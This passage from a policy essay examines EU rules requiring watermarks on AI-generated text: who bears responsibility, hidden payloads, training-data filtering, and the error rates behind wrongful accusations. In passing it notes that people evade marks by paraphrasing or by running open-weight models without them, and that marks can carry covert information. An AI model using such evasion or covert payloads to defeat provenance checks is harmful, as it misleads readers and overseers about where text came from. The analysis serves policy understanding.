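Treating a clean result as proof of human authorship would also benefit people who hide their AI use well. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* raises the concern that skilled AI users will escape suspicion even more easily if watermarks come to be seen as the authoritative test. A student who had carefully reworded a model's essay could then present a certificate of human authorship in their defence. Schools and publishers would do better not to issue such certificates.

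### Who is responsible for a marked text

A mark points to whoever held the key, provided nobody has stolen the key or forged the mark. In Hof's example, the key holder would be one of the hundred companies running the model, not DeepSeek. The mark doesn't identify the person who typed the prompt, the editor who approved the article or the troll who later added a false sentence.

The Act assigns duties according to what people do with the text. The provider has to mark it, and a publisher who uses AI to inform the public has to label the result or take editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg tells its clients that Anthropic's watermark doesn't replace their own duty to disclose. It adds that the Commission has said explicitly that an invisible mark on a deepfake doesn't satisfy the separate duty to inform viewers.

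The label warns readers that nobody has taken responsibility for a text, while the hidden mark records something about how the text was produced. There is therefore less of a contradiction than The Next Web suggests when it says that a wholly AI-written article can go unlabelled because an editor approved it, while everything Claude writes carries a mark. It would be a mistake to report a publisher for breaking the law merely because a detector found a mark in an unlabelled article. The investigator would also have to find out whether the subject was of public interest and whether anybody had reviewed the text, and a detector can't determine either.

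*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) mentions multi-bit watermarks that record the provider or the time of generation. The Code encourages providers to record the system's name, the company and a timestamp. These records would help an investigator find the provider, but responsibility for a defamatory leaflet would still depend on who wrote the prompt, who edited the output and who distributed it.

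### What else a marked text may hold

A positive result also doesn't show that a text is free of other hidden messages, because a watermarked text can also contain a covert payload, and the watermark itself may encode additional information.

The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring signatories to include any additional information in a watermark in the detection results. A company that secretly added an account number but showed users only a yes or no would break this commitment. The commitment is valuable but hard to enforce from outside, and it can't cover a payload that someone other than the provider adds to the text.

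The rules on what information a mark may carry are also uneven. The Code encourages richer metadata that excludes privacy-sensitive information, but its measure on watermarks has no such restriction. Puccetti places techniques that encode longer messages outside the scope of Article 50 because they do more than the law requires. Data protection law would presumably apply to a mark that identified a customer, but the marking rule neither requires nor clearly forbids such a mark.

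A company's security team therefore shouldn't let a document through its filters just because it carries a recognised watermark.

### The case for marking text anyway

All four inferences fail as general rules, but the law may still be worthwhile if people use the marks for something less demanding. Puccetti found that watermarking adds little computation compared with running the model, and found no significant loss of quality, which agrees with Google's comparison of about 20 million Gemini responses. Once a provider has set up watermarking, it can mark billions of replies without anyone having to remember to label them.

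The developer Donn Felker argued that watermarks also benefit model companies by helping them avoid training on machine-written text, which he compared to a snake eating itself. Suppose a company collects a million documents, of which 10% are marked, and its detector performs as in the school example. Discarding everything flagged removes 80,000 marked documents and 9,000 unmarked ones, which reduces the marked share to about 2%. Losing the unmarked documents harms nobody. To remove other providers' output as well as its own, the company would need access to their detectors.

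Many people who paste a chatbot's answer into a report aren't trying to deceive anyone, but a mark still lets later readers find out where the words came from. Aadit Sheth, of The Narrative Company, argued that audiences should be able to tell whether what they read reflects a person's thinking. The Commission wants people to adjust their trust accordingly and lists fraud, impersonation and consumer deception among the risks.

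A legal duty to mark AI-generated text also reduces the commercial disadvantage of marking it, at least among companies that regulators can reach. If only one company marked its output, it could lose customers to a company that didn't. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI dropped earlier watermarking plans after a survey in which almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it marked text.

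### Why critics expect little good from it

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers and leave the watermark out. The Next Web calls the duty to mark text close to unenforceable for such models. Puccetti points out that individuals can also retrain them into new models with different abilities. The hundred hosting companies in Hof's example must mark text if they serve the European market, but nobody can check what a private person generates at home.

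People can easily evade detection by rewording the text, even if the model that wrote it adds a watermark. The Code forbids signatories to sell or promote tools meant to defeat the marks, but a general-purpose chatbot that can reword text has many other uses, so it isn't clearly such a tool. Companies must prohibit tampering in their terms of use, but that provision covers metadata, so it wouldn't stop anyone from paraphrasing a watermarked essay.

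Evasion and wrongful accusation make each other worse. Most people who bother to remove a mark have something to hide. As they disappear from the flagged group, false alarms and people who used AI openly or for translation make up a larger share of it. Mike Masnick compares the mark to a scarlet letter in the title of his Techdirt article, *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). The Monash writer similarly fears that people will treat a watermark as a sign of wrongdoing even when the author had good reason to use AI.

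The critics are right that evasion is a decisive objection to any rule meant to catch determined cheats. It is a weak objection to filtering training data, because few people reword text to get it into a company's data set. The danger of wrongful accusation comes mostly from what institutions do with a detection result. A law can require marks without allowing a school to punish anyone on the basis of one. So far, the European rules require marks but do not rule out such punishment.

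### Which uses tolerate error

Estimating how much text on a website carries a given mark is among the safest uses, because known errors can cancel out over a large sample. If a detector flags a share *r* of the texts, the estimated share with the mark is

$$m = \frac{r-f}{d-f}$$

With the same 80% detection rate and 1% false positive rate, a researcher who saw 8.9% of texts flagged would correctly estimate that 10% were watermarked, but would not know which ones. The estimate would be too low if people had edited many of the texts, and it would not include text from models that don't add a watermark.

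Platforms can tolerate much less error when a flag removes a post or reduces its audience than when it only adds a note that a model may have processed the post. Many posts are also too short to carry a detectable mark. Brookings warns that even a 1% false positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for spam detection or education. At that rate, a mail service that blocked flagged messages would wrongly block 10,000 of every million unmarked ones. Many of the correctly flagged messages would be ordinary letters that someone had asked a model to translate.

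Publishers can use a detector to decide which freelance articles to ask about. They should ask what the writer used the model for, because translating an interview and inventing one may leave equally strong watermarks. A detector can't replace the editorial review that exempts an article from labelling.

Before they accuse a student, schools need other evidence, such as drafts, notes or a conversation about the essay. Puccetti expects schools to make more use of self-contained AI systems whose logs tutors can read. Logs are better evidence than a watermark because they show what the student asked and how much of the answer the student used. However, they cover only work done inside the system, and they expose the student's half-formed ideas to the tutor.

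A court could admit a detector's result as one piece of evidence if the provider disclosed the error rates for texts of that length and kind. If the result is signed, it would also establish which text was tested and when. The judge would still need a reason, apart from the test, to think the text was marked, because a 1% false positive rate does not mean a 99% probability of guilt. If investigators found the defendant by scanning 100,000 unrelated documents, they should have expected about 1,000 false matches at that rate.
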